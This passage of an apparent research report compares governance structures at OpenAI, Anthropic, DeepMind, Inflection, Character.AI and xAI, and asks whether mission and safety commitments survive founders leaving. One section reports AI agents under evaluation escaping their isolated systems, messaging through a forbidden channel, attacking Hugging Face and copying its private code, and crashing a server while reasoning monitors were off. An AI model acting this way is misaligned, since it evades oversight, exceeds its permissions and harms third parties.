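David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired, testified at the trial about Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the restructuring in 2025. He said that in both deals the non-profit gave up a lot of value without properly assessing what it got in return, though he was assuming that Musk's lawyers had their facts right. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether there was any part of its mission the non-profit could not afford, given that its stake was by then worth about $200 billion. Schizer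 answered that it could have had more. Brockman, who had returned as president, revealed that his own share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

The outcome gives little reason to expect a departed founder or donor to protect an organisation's purpose in court. An organisation can move away from its mission through decisions that each look minor or necessary. A donor may therefore have little evidence if they sue early, but miss the filing deadline if they wait until the change is obvious. In OpenAI's case, this leaves the attorneys general as the most important outside enforcers.

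### The first year under the new rules

The best evidence that the committee's power works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Delays cost a company money, so by the standard used for the open-source projects, these requests count in favour of the commitment. They would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had disclosed which models they concerned, how long the delays lasted and what the committee had found.

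A harder test came that summer, when AI models that OpenAI was training and evaluating broke out of the isolated systems meant to contain them. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's own reports, about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and copied some of its private code.

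OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI recognised its models' part in the attack about a week later, after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. OpenAI's head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack.

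Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee had the same problem as the directors in 2023, who could not oversee what they did not hear about. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that it has its own staff. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grant-making organisation.

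Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, until it could move the work to more secure systems. It thought Astra might have reached a "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. The pause delayed work on an important product, so it is further evidence that safety rules can restrain the company. But it also followed a public embarrassment that had brought in the police, so it is hard to tell how much the rules contributed to the pause.

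Those rules are mainly in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy for deciding when a model is safe to develop and release. An internal group assesses the risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision, which the Foundation's committee can overrule. OpenAI had promised to review the policy at least once a year and to update it before any model reached a critical level. It announced in August that it would update the policy, but by September 2026 it had not changed the text since April 2025. It classed Astra as critical before it had written down which safeguards such a model needs, and has since released it.

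In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older policy:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
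| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The older policy remains in effect, so OpenAI has not formally withdrawn its stricter promises. But those promises are voluntary, whereas California can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of the framework it publishes under the state's law. OpenAI's framework contains only the weaker promises, so a future chief executive could drop the stricter ones at much less legal risk.

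In July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. Each runs a financial company that is a customer of OpenAI. In September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He is the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board, though he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI.

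His appointment addresses part of Campbell's complaint about the directors' experience. It also put an open critic of the industry on the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15 percent risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years, and wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Outsiders could verify very little about the committee he was joining, because OpenAI had not published the contract that gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety decisions.

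## Anthropic: rules for control after the founders leave

Anthropic's seven co-founders all worked at OpenAI before starting the company in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation (PBC) whose purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But shareholders normally choose a PBC's directors, and can pick people who give the purpose little weight. In September 2023 Anthropic announced a trust to address this problem. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who would elect some of the directors at first and eventually a majority. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as the company's main addition to the standard PBC.

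Two months after that announcement, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and then had to take him back. Anthropic has had no such public dispute. Its founders still run the company, so its rules for their departure are untested. Many of those rules became public only when the company prepared to sell shares. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and a private sale raised another $26 billion.

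### Five kinds of share

At most companies a share carries both a vote and a claim on profits. Anthropic separates the two and also gives different holders votes on different subjects. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains most of the details. "General votes" in the table are open to shareholders as a whole and include elections for the directors the trust does not choose.

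| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes while Class F exists | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | One share, held by Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
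| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Each founder also has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. That implies roughly 17 billion shares, of which the seven founders own about a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings. As Lichtenberg notes, a founder could give away 98 percent and still have a say in the Class F vote, and issuing new shares doesn't dilute that vote. In Wasserman's study of internet companies, founders were more likely to lose the top job with each round of outside investment. Anthropic's founders raised more than $100 billion in November and kept their majority of general votes. But they do not control the trust's seats,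 so a majority of the board could still dismiss a founder as chief executive.

Class N shares keep Amazon and Google out of general votes. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they become voting Class A shares. Anthropic still depends on both companies for computing capacity, even though they can't vote. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either, but it helped bring Altman back.

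### Who elects the seven directors

The trust elects four of the seven directors. Who elects the other three depends on the founders.

| Situation | The trust's four seats | The other three seats |
|---|---|---|
| The founders agree | The trust | The founders, through Class F |
| The founders are deadlocked | The trust | Class A shareholders |
| Fewer than three founders have been in Founder LLC for 90 days | The trust | Class A shareholders, with staggered three-year terms |
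| The founders and employees act together against the trust | The trust, unless they change its powers | The founders, through Class F |

The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it looks. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) points out that one of the four seats carries additional approval requirements, so the trust can freely fill only three. A vacancy can also leave the trust without a majority. In early October, before the share sale, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed three directors whom the trust had elected: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was vacant. The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi,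 whom investors had elected through their own class of shares. If the three directors elected by the trust had voted against the other three, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote, because the rules then in force let the chief executive break ties.

Since the share sale, investors have had no board seat of their own to fill. When the founders agree, their 50.1 percent of the vote outweighs all Class A votes combined. A majority of the founders remaining in Founder LLC decides how to cast those votes, so four founders are enough while all seven remain. If only three remained, two could decide every general vote.

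If the founders deadlock, their Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose six founders remain and divide three against three over a candidate for the board. If Class A shareholders vote 70 to 30 in favour, their 49.9 percent of the vote splits into 34.93 for and 14.97 against, and the founders' 50.1 percent splits into 35.07 and 15.03. The candidate wins by 70 to 30, so the Class A shareholders decide the outcome. This rule keeps a quarrel among the founders from paralysing the company and gives them a good reason to settle it before the vote.

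Class F also has a sunset, a rule that ends a special power after a date or event. The share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. It has no fixed end date, so it could last for decades if at least three founders stay.

After it lapses, Class A shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board also divides into three groups of similar size, which serve three-year terms. With seven directors, the groups might have two, two and three members, and only one group would face election each year. Companies once used such boards to deter hostile takeovers, but large American companies have mostly returned to electing every director annually, which makes directors more responsive to shareholders.

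Staggered terms add little protection while the trust elects four directors, because even a buyer who acquired every Class A share could choose only three. They would matter more if the trust also lost its power, because shareholders would then presumably elect the whole board, and a hostile buyer would need two annual elections to win a majority.

The trust's Class T stock does not expire, so the trust gains power relative to everyone else as the founders leave. In Mowshowitz's reading, it would eventually run Anthropic. By then it would have had years of practice at choosing directors, whereas Python's first council had to learn its job after van Rossum resigned. This depends on the trust surviving, with its powers intact, until the founders have left.

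### Overruling the trust

People outside the company argued for years about whether the trust had real power, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, though the details were unclear. He thought Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The trust had appointed a director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, but nobody opposed the appointment, so it didn't show whether the trust could act against stockholders' wishes.

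Just before the prospectus came out, loops examined the company's charter and found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholder. So loops concluded that any means of dismantling the trust had to be in the secret agreement.

Anthropic published the agreement with its prospectus. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Class E, the employees' share, appears to give employees their say in this. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties, so the founders could not do it alone. Stein-Perlman was right that the trust's authority depended on other people's tolerance. While Class F lasts, though, the founders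 and staff are a greater threat to the trust than outside investors are.

At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the founder against the board, without a formal vote. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote on some matters, which could restrain the founders. Founders who wanted to abandon the mission would have to persuade staff, many of whom presumably joined because of it. But staff who own Anthropic shares may also resent a trust whose directors hold back a profitable model. Debian relies on a three-to-one majority, while Anthropic relies more on getting several groups to agree. This protects the trust only when the groups want different things.

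### The trustees

The founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees now elect their own successors and serve one-year terms. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who neglects the work, and also one who disagrees with the others. Ruby Central's board also chose its own members, so the maintainers it had angered had no vote on new board members.

In October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat:

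- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on national security.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US central bank, joined in mid-2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined that month, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported.

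Anthropic said when it announced Bernanke's appointment that its trustees hold no equity and take no share of its profits. None of the four trustees was a company director in October, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's trustees are therefore better placed to disagree with the directors they appoint, and less likely to profit from staying quiet.

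The trustees are weaker on expertise. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields they are meant to know, but none of the four has made a career in it. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the original trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. An economist or a health executive can judge whether a director is honest and independent, which is a large part of the trust's work, but will find it much harder to tell whether a technical argument for a model's safety is sound.

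Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission, but could also raise doubts about the trust's independence. Trustees who share the founders' beliefs will probably defend the mission against investors, but may find it much harder to oppose the founders.

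The trustees have few direct powers. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They elect and remove directors and give advice. They can also comment in public, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust.

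Outsiders will struggle to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma explains that to do so, an investor or group must have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year, not counting the founders' Class F share or any shares that trustees own, and must keep that stake until the lawsuit ends. A Reuters article published by KSL put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so a stake of that size would cost something like $100 billion. Voting trustees, the company and Founder LLC can also enforce the agreement. If the founders and trustees agreed to ignore part of it, only a very large investor could sue them over the agreement, and such an investor might welcome a weaker trust.

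Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. If someone with no obligation to the mission acquired Class T, directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", KSL reports. They would still have a duty to balance profit against that purpose, but the new holder would choose most of the directors. *Longitudinal review*, a website highly critical of Anthropic, argues that PBC law mostly gives directors discretion and sets few hard limits. If so, the purpose alone would offer much less protection than the trust does.

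### The argument for insulating the company

Anthropic mainly argues that shareholders could otherwise force it to put profit first. It calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". People bought Class A shares even though Anthropic warned them that they would generally be unable to affect the result of any vote.

Public investors have become used to such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies can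 insist on keeping control. The figures also don't measure whether founders kept their promises to anyone other than investors.

There is much less evidence about guardians of a mission, and it is less encouraging. Only three for-profit companies have ever given such guardians power to override investors, according to Fortune's (2026) report on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. They are the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's has accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing the Ben & Jerry's chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism. Three companies are too few to establish a failure rate, but the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI each lost a serious dispute despite their formal powers.

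Anthropic also wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", which is sensible for a company whose technology changes every few months. Debian's three-to-one rule, for example, also protected wording that a majority of voters were later willing to repeal. But if the founders and employees can change the trust's powers to correct a mistake, they can also change them when the trust is right but its decisions are expensive.

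Because the trust elects most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that the company has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. Investors who hoped the trust would reduce the founders' influence over the board might reasonably object.

### Who can stop a release

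Suppose Anthropic has promised customers a new model and reserved the computing capacity to run it, but its safety team then asks for more testing. Sharma uses a case like this to ask who could insist on delaying the release if the chief executive objected.

The prospectus describes how Anthropic decides whether to release a model but does not clearly identify who makes the final decision. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether each model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, limit access to it or keep it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this process. In October its members were Liddell and Narasimhan, both of whom the trust had elected. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. OpenAI's rules are clearer because they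 let its Foundation's safety committee halt a release.

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company has assessed a model's risks properly and whether its plans are adequate. The board and the trust must also approve the Risk Report, but only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

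This may explain why Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss summary of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. The trust can refuse approval in that one situation, and it can remove directors after any decision it dislikes, but it has no general right to stop a release. Its one direct veto comes from a policy that the company can revise, not from the charter.

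Sharma proposes that boards plan in advance for a 90-day delay, to find out whether they could afford one. Anthropic probably could afford it. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Even if all sales stopped for three months, its cash would cover the lost revenue several times over, and it could keep selling its old models while a new one was delayed. The company would worry more about falling behind. Mowshowitz summarizes its central plan as using AI to improve AI, and says it expects to lose to its competitors if that plan fails.

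### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and described the safeguards needed at each level. Under earlier versions, the company promised to stop if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. *Longitudinal review* quotes the phrase "will pause training until".

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. It said parts of its original plan had not worked, and it changed its main safety objectives from firm commitments into public goals.

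Suppose a lab finds that its half-trained model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and its safeguards won't be ready for six months. The old promise would require the lab to stop training until they were. Under the new policy, the lab could argue that finishing the model would add little risk because a competitor already sells an equally dangerous one. The trust and the board could reject that argument. If they accepted it, training would continue, and the competitor could later make the same argument by pointing to the lab's model.

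Anthropic's promise to pause is considerably weaker now that it depends on what other companies do. There is a serious argument for the change, since a pause by one careful company could let less careful ones take the lead and might leave the public no safer. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it promised to pause without waiting for them.

Anthropic at least made the change publicly, as Debian did with its 2022 firmware amendment, but it did not need the three-to-one majority that Debian required. The promise was never in Anthropic's charter, so the company could rewrite its policy without the agreement of employees or shareholders. Its board approves changes after consulting the trust.

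The founders who made the promise were still in charge when the company withdrew it, and no outside investor had taken over. The Class F share may protect them from shareholders who care only about profit, but it can't stop the founders from giving up a commitment themselves.

They have kept other commitments even when doing so hurt the company. In the same month, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI took a contract with the department. That refusal limited what one customer could do with finished models, whereas a pause would have stopped Anthropic from building its next model while its competitors carried on.

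## DeepMind, Inflection, Character.AI and xAI: founders who sold, left or merged their companies

Anthropic designed its trust to outlast the founders, but DeepMind, Inflection, Character.AI and xAI had no independent body with comparable power over a new owner. DeepMind's founders sold their company and spent years trying to regain some independence. The founders of Inflection and Character.AI took jobs at much larger companies. Elon Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company.

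### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google bought it in 2014, for $400 million according to Sifted. The founders wanted Google's money and computers, but they did not want Google alone to decide how to use an AGI.

According to 9to5Google, Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It promised an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created", and prevented Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. The founders also asked that armed forces never use their technology.

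On paper, this board had more direct power than Anthropic's trust, which acts mainly by choosing directors. But DeepMind and Google kept its membership secret, and all three founders were rumoured to sit on it, so it may not have been independent of them. Its main power also depended on somebody agreeing that a system was AGI, a term with no settled definition. A model could earn billions or do serious harm before anyone agreed it was AGI. Meanwhile, Google owned the company and covered its large losses.

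DeepMind's leaders kept negotiating for more independence. They suggested a legal structure like a non-profit's, arguing that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google rejected the request, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over, according to The Verge (2021), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson. The founders had the most bargaining power before they sold. Afterwards they could threaten to resign, but Google would have kept the technology.

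In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to compete better with rivals. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. By the summer of 2026 it had agreed to let the US Defense Department use its models for a very wide range of purposes, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent this, resigned.

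Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 to concentrate on science. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, who focuses mainly on the lab's Gemini models, as saying that the lab's mission to build AI responsibly "does not change". That mission is broad enough for Google to keep it while abandoning the founders' much more specific condition about military use.

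The sale to Google gave DeepMind the resources for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel prize. Google DeepMind has also published a safety framework for its most capable models, but Google can revise it without outside approval.

### Inflection: Microsoft hires the founders

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and started Inflection with Karén Simonyan, another former DeepMind researcher, and the investor Reid Hoffman. They made it a public benefit corporation (PBC). Inflection built a friendly chatbot called Pi and raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to train larger models.

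In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 staff. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use Inflection's models and partly for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit. Hoffman stayed on its board, and a new chief executive, Sean White, shifted the company's focus to adapting AI for businesses. Inflection soon stopped trying to build the most capable models.

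In a hire-and-license deal like this one, a large company hires the people it wants from a start-up and pays for the right to use the start-up's technology. The start-up keeps its name, customers and legal liabilities. The buyer may hope to avoid the competition review that an ordinary takeover attracts, though Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's deal counted as a merger before allowing it in September 2024.

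Inflection's status as a PBC stayed with the company when the founders left, and it placed no duty on Microsoft.

Inflection's safety commitments also stayed with the company when its researchers moved to Microsoft. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that gave the White House voluntary commitments, including outside testing before they released models more powerful than any then available. A company that no longer builds such models can keep this promise without doing anything. The researchers were still working under the same commitments at Microsoft, but only because Microsoft had made them itself. Hiring Inflection's staff would not have obliged it to do so.

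### Character.AI: the founders return to Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk to AI characters, many created by other users. According to a lawsuit reported by The Verge (2024), Shazeer said that large companies had "too much brand risk" to "ever launch anything fun", and that he wanted to "maximally accelerate" the technology. These reasons for starting the company were almost the opposite of those behind DeepMind's ethics board.

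In August 2024 both men went back to Google with some of their researchers. Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO* says Google received a non-exclusive licence to the company's existing language models, so Character.AI could still use them and license them to others. Character.AI's top lawyer, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) puts the deal at $2.7 billion and reports that about 100 employees questioned Perella at a staff retreat days later.

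The money bought out the investors, and Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars. The employees who stayed took ownership of the company, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Capital Brief reports that Google hired about a fifth of the staff and left the company with enough money for 18 months. Character.AI then stopped training frontier models, which Perella said had become "insanely expensive". It had told investors that its great advantage was owning both its models and a popular product, and Futurism argues that dropping the models undercut that promise.

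Character.AI's safety rules became stricter after its founders left. In February 2024, while the founders were still in charge, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had talked to its chatbots for months, died by suicide. His mother sued that October. In November 2025 the company ended open-ended chats for users under 18, and Fortune (2025) reports that it cited questions from regulators as one reason. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI were settling lawsuits from several families. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names both founders as defendants alongside the company, even though they had left.

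### Bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's statement to the court:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | $13.8 million a month |
| Computing costs, 2025 | $10 million a month |
| Computing costs, January to August 2026 | $56.1 million in total, or about $7 million a month |
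| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $19.7 million in total |
| Revenue in its best month | $5.3 million |
| Loss, August 2026 | $8–9 million a month |

Computing alone therefore cost more in an average month of 2026 than the company had ever earned in a single month. The company had already cut costs by adapting models that other developers had published. It also blamed legal costs, though Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company itself said the business was unsustainable even without them.

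These figures do not show that the founders' departure caused the failure. Computing costs were highest in 2024, and the founders ran the company for the first seven months of that year. Had they stayed, the founders might have attracted more investment through their skills and reputation, but they might also have spent it on training ever larger models. Many employees later quit because they doubted the company would last, which probably made its recovery harder.

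Disney's deal with Character.AI resembled Google's on a much smaller scale. In September 2026 Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its chief technology officer (Manfredi, *Disney Taps AI Vet Karandeep Anand as Chief Technology Officer*, 18 September 2026). Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) mentions a services agreement with Disney dated the same day. The day after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, Disney agreed to pay $20 million, less than 1 percent of the reported value of Google's deal, for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology.

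### The auction of users' chats

The rest of the business went to auction on 1 December. The auction included the name, the app, the models and the records of more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The records included private conversations with characters posing as therapists, and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

Character.AI had told its users that it did not sell personal information, according to the attorneys general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). But a bankrupt company can sell assets "free and clear" of earlier claims if it meets certain conditions, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains. This attracts buyers who don't want to inherit the seller's debts and lawsuits. If a sale of personal data would break the seller's privacy policy, American law requires the court to first appoint an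 independent privacy ombudsman and consider whether the sale would violate other laws.

Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any sale of the Character.AI platform. The company's draft contract included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million and had been incorporated one day before Character.AI selected its bid. The user privacy promises in its contract would end when the sale closed, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026).

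*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the contract did not limit how the buyer could use the records or pass them on. Character.AI also asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would hurt it competitively. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the buyer's owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund.

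By late November, 42 attorneys general were asking the court to reject the terms of the sale, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive user information from it. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that the court should also hold back the models until it knew whether the company had built them with data it had no right to use.

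Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.ai said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or data. Adults' chats would move with the platform so that users could keep their accounts, the company said, and the buyer was committed to the existing safety and privacy standards. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

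Excluding minors' data met part of the attorneys general's minimum demand, so their pressure probably helped. But the buyer would still get adults' chats, including sensitive ones. Its commitment to privacy is weak protection unless the court writes it into the order approving the sale, and users have little reason to trust the good intentions of a buyer with no public record.

### xAI: the founder stays and the purpose goes

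Musk started xAI with 11 others in 2023 and registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. The Decoder reports that Nevada law required a public report and a yearly outside assessment of whether the company was benefiting society, but xAI never published a report.

xAI gave up its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites reports of the state's records. Musk was suing OpenAI over its public mission at the time. A year later, his lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in court papers. xAI didn't need approval from a separate body to make the change, whereas OpenAI would now need the OpenAI Foundation's approval.

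xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. Musk led both companies in each deal, so xAI's owners did not have to find a buyer who shared xAI's purpose.

At least six of xAI's 11 other co-founders had left by the middle of that month. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would back AI safety research. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures within days of the SpaceX deal. None of them had a formal power comparable to the shared vote of Anthropic's founders, so xAI lost their expertise, but control of the company did not change.

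xAI's promises about dangerous models were separate from its corporate status. In the same month that it gave up that status, it joined other developers at a summit in Seoul in promising to publish a policy on severe risks. It issued a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline to finish it in May, and published a full version in August. In July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report, which followed about a month later.

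xAI was therefore already late with its safety commitments before it joined SpaceX. The merger did not in itself cancel the August policy, but it gave outsiders no new way to enforce it. The California law that lets the state fine a developer for breaking its published safety framework offers firmer protection, because a large developer remains subject to it after a change of owner.

### Why these exits are not forks

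When contributors forked Redis, they took the last version under the old licence and kept offering it on the same terms, so users could follow them. Shazeer and De Freitas left Character.AI for Google, which bought the right to use the company's technology, but Character.AI's users got no right to copy that technology and start again elsewhere.

| Kind of exit | What moves | Which promises apply afterwards |
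|---|---|---|
| Open-source fork | Contributors, with a copy of the code | The old licence still covers the copied code; the new leaders decide whether to keep other promises |
| Sale of the company, as at DeepMind | Ownership of everything | Those in the sale contract, if someone can enforce them |
| Hire-and-license deal, as at Inflection and Character.AI | Founders, selected staff and a right to use the technology | The old company's promises stay with it; the new employer has only its own and any in the licence |
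| Bankruptcy sale, as at Character.AI | The product, models and users' records | Those in the contract, the court's order and the law |
| Merger under the same founder, as at xAI | Ownership of everything | Existing policies, until the owner changes them |

A start-up might promise never to let an army use its model. If a larger company then hires the founders and buys a licence for any lawful use, it can sell the same model to an army even while the start-up keeps its promise.

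The founders could have insisted on a licence that ruled out military use. But if the larger company broke that term, the start-up would have to sue, possibly while depending on the licence payment and without the people who had cared most about the promise. DeepMind's founders had a contract and stayed for years to defend it, but still could not get the independence they wanted from the company that funded their research.

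## Which open-source mechanisms could work at an AI company

DeepMind's founders relied on a contract with the company that funded them. Open-source projects have used other methods to hold leaders and owners to their promises, but those methods worked under conditions that an AI lab may not meet.

| Mechanism | What made it work in open source | Does a lab meet the condition? | Nearest instrument at a lab |
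|---|---|---|---|
| Elected council | Voters do the work and gain little money from the result | Partly: staff do the work but own valuable shares | Employees' votes at Anthropic (Class E) |
| Entrenched commitment | The promise is precise, and ordinary decision-makers can't change it alone | For the mission, largely; for safety policies, mostly no | The OpenAI Foundation's consent to a change of mission |
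| Separate owner of key assets | The owner holds what a leader needs in order to act | No | A trust or foundation that holds votes |
| Threat of a fork | Contributors can leave with a working copy | No, except for models with published weights | Staff leaving together for a rival |
| Written continuity procedure | Trusted people can meet quickly, and several already have access | Yes | A designated alternate for the chief executive |
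| Staged vetting of successors | Colleagues can watch a candidate's work for years | Partly | Promotion from within |

### An elected council

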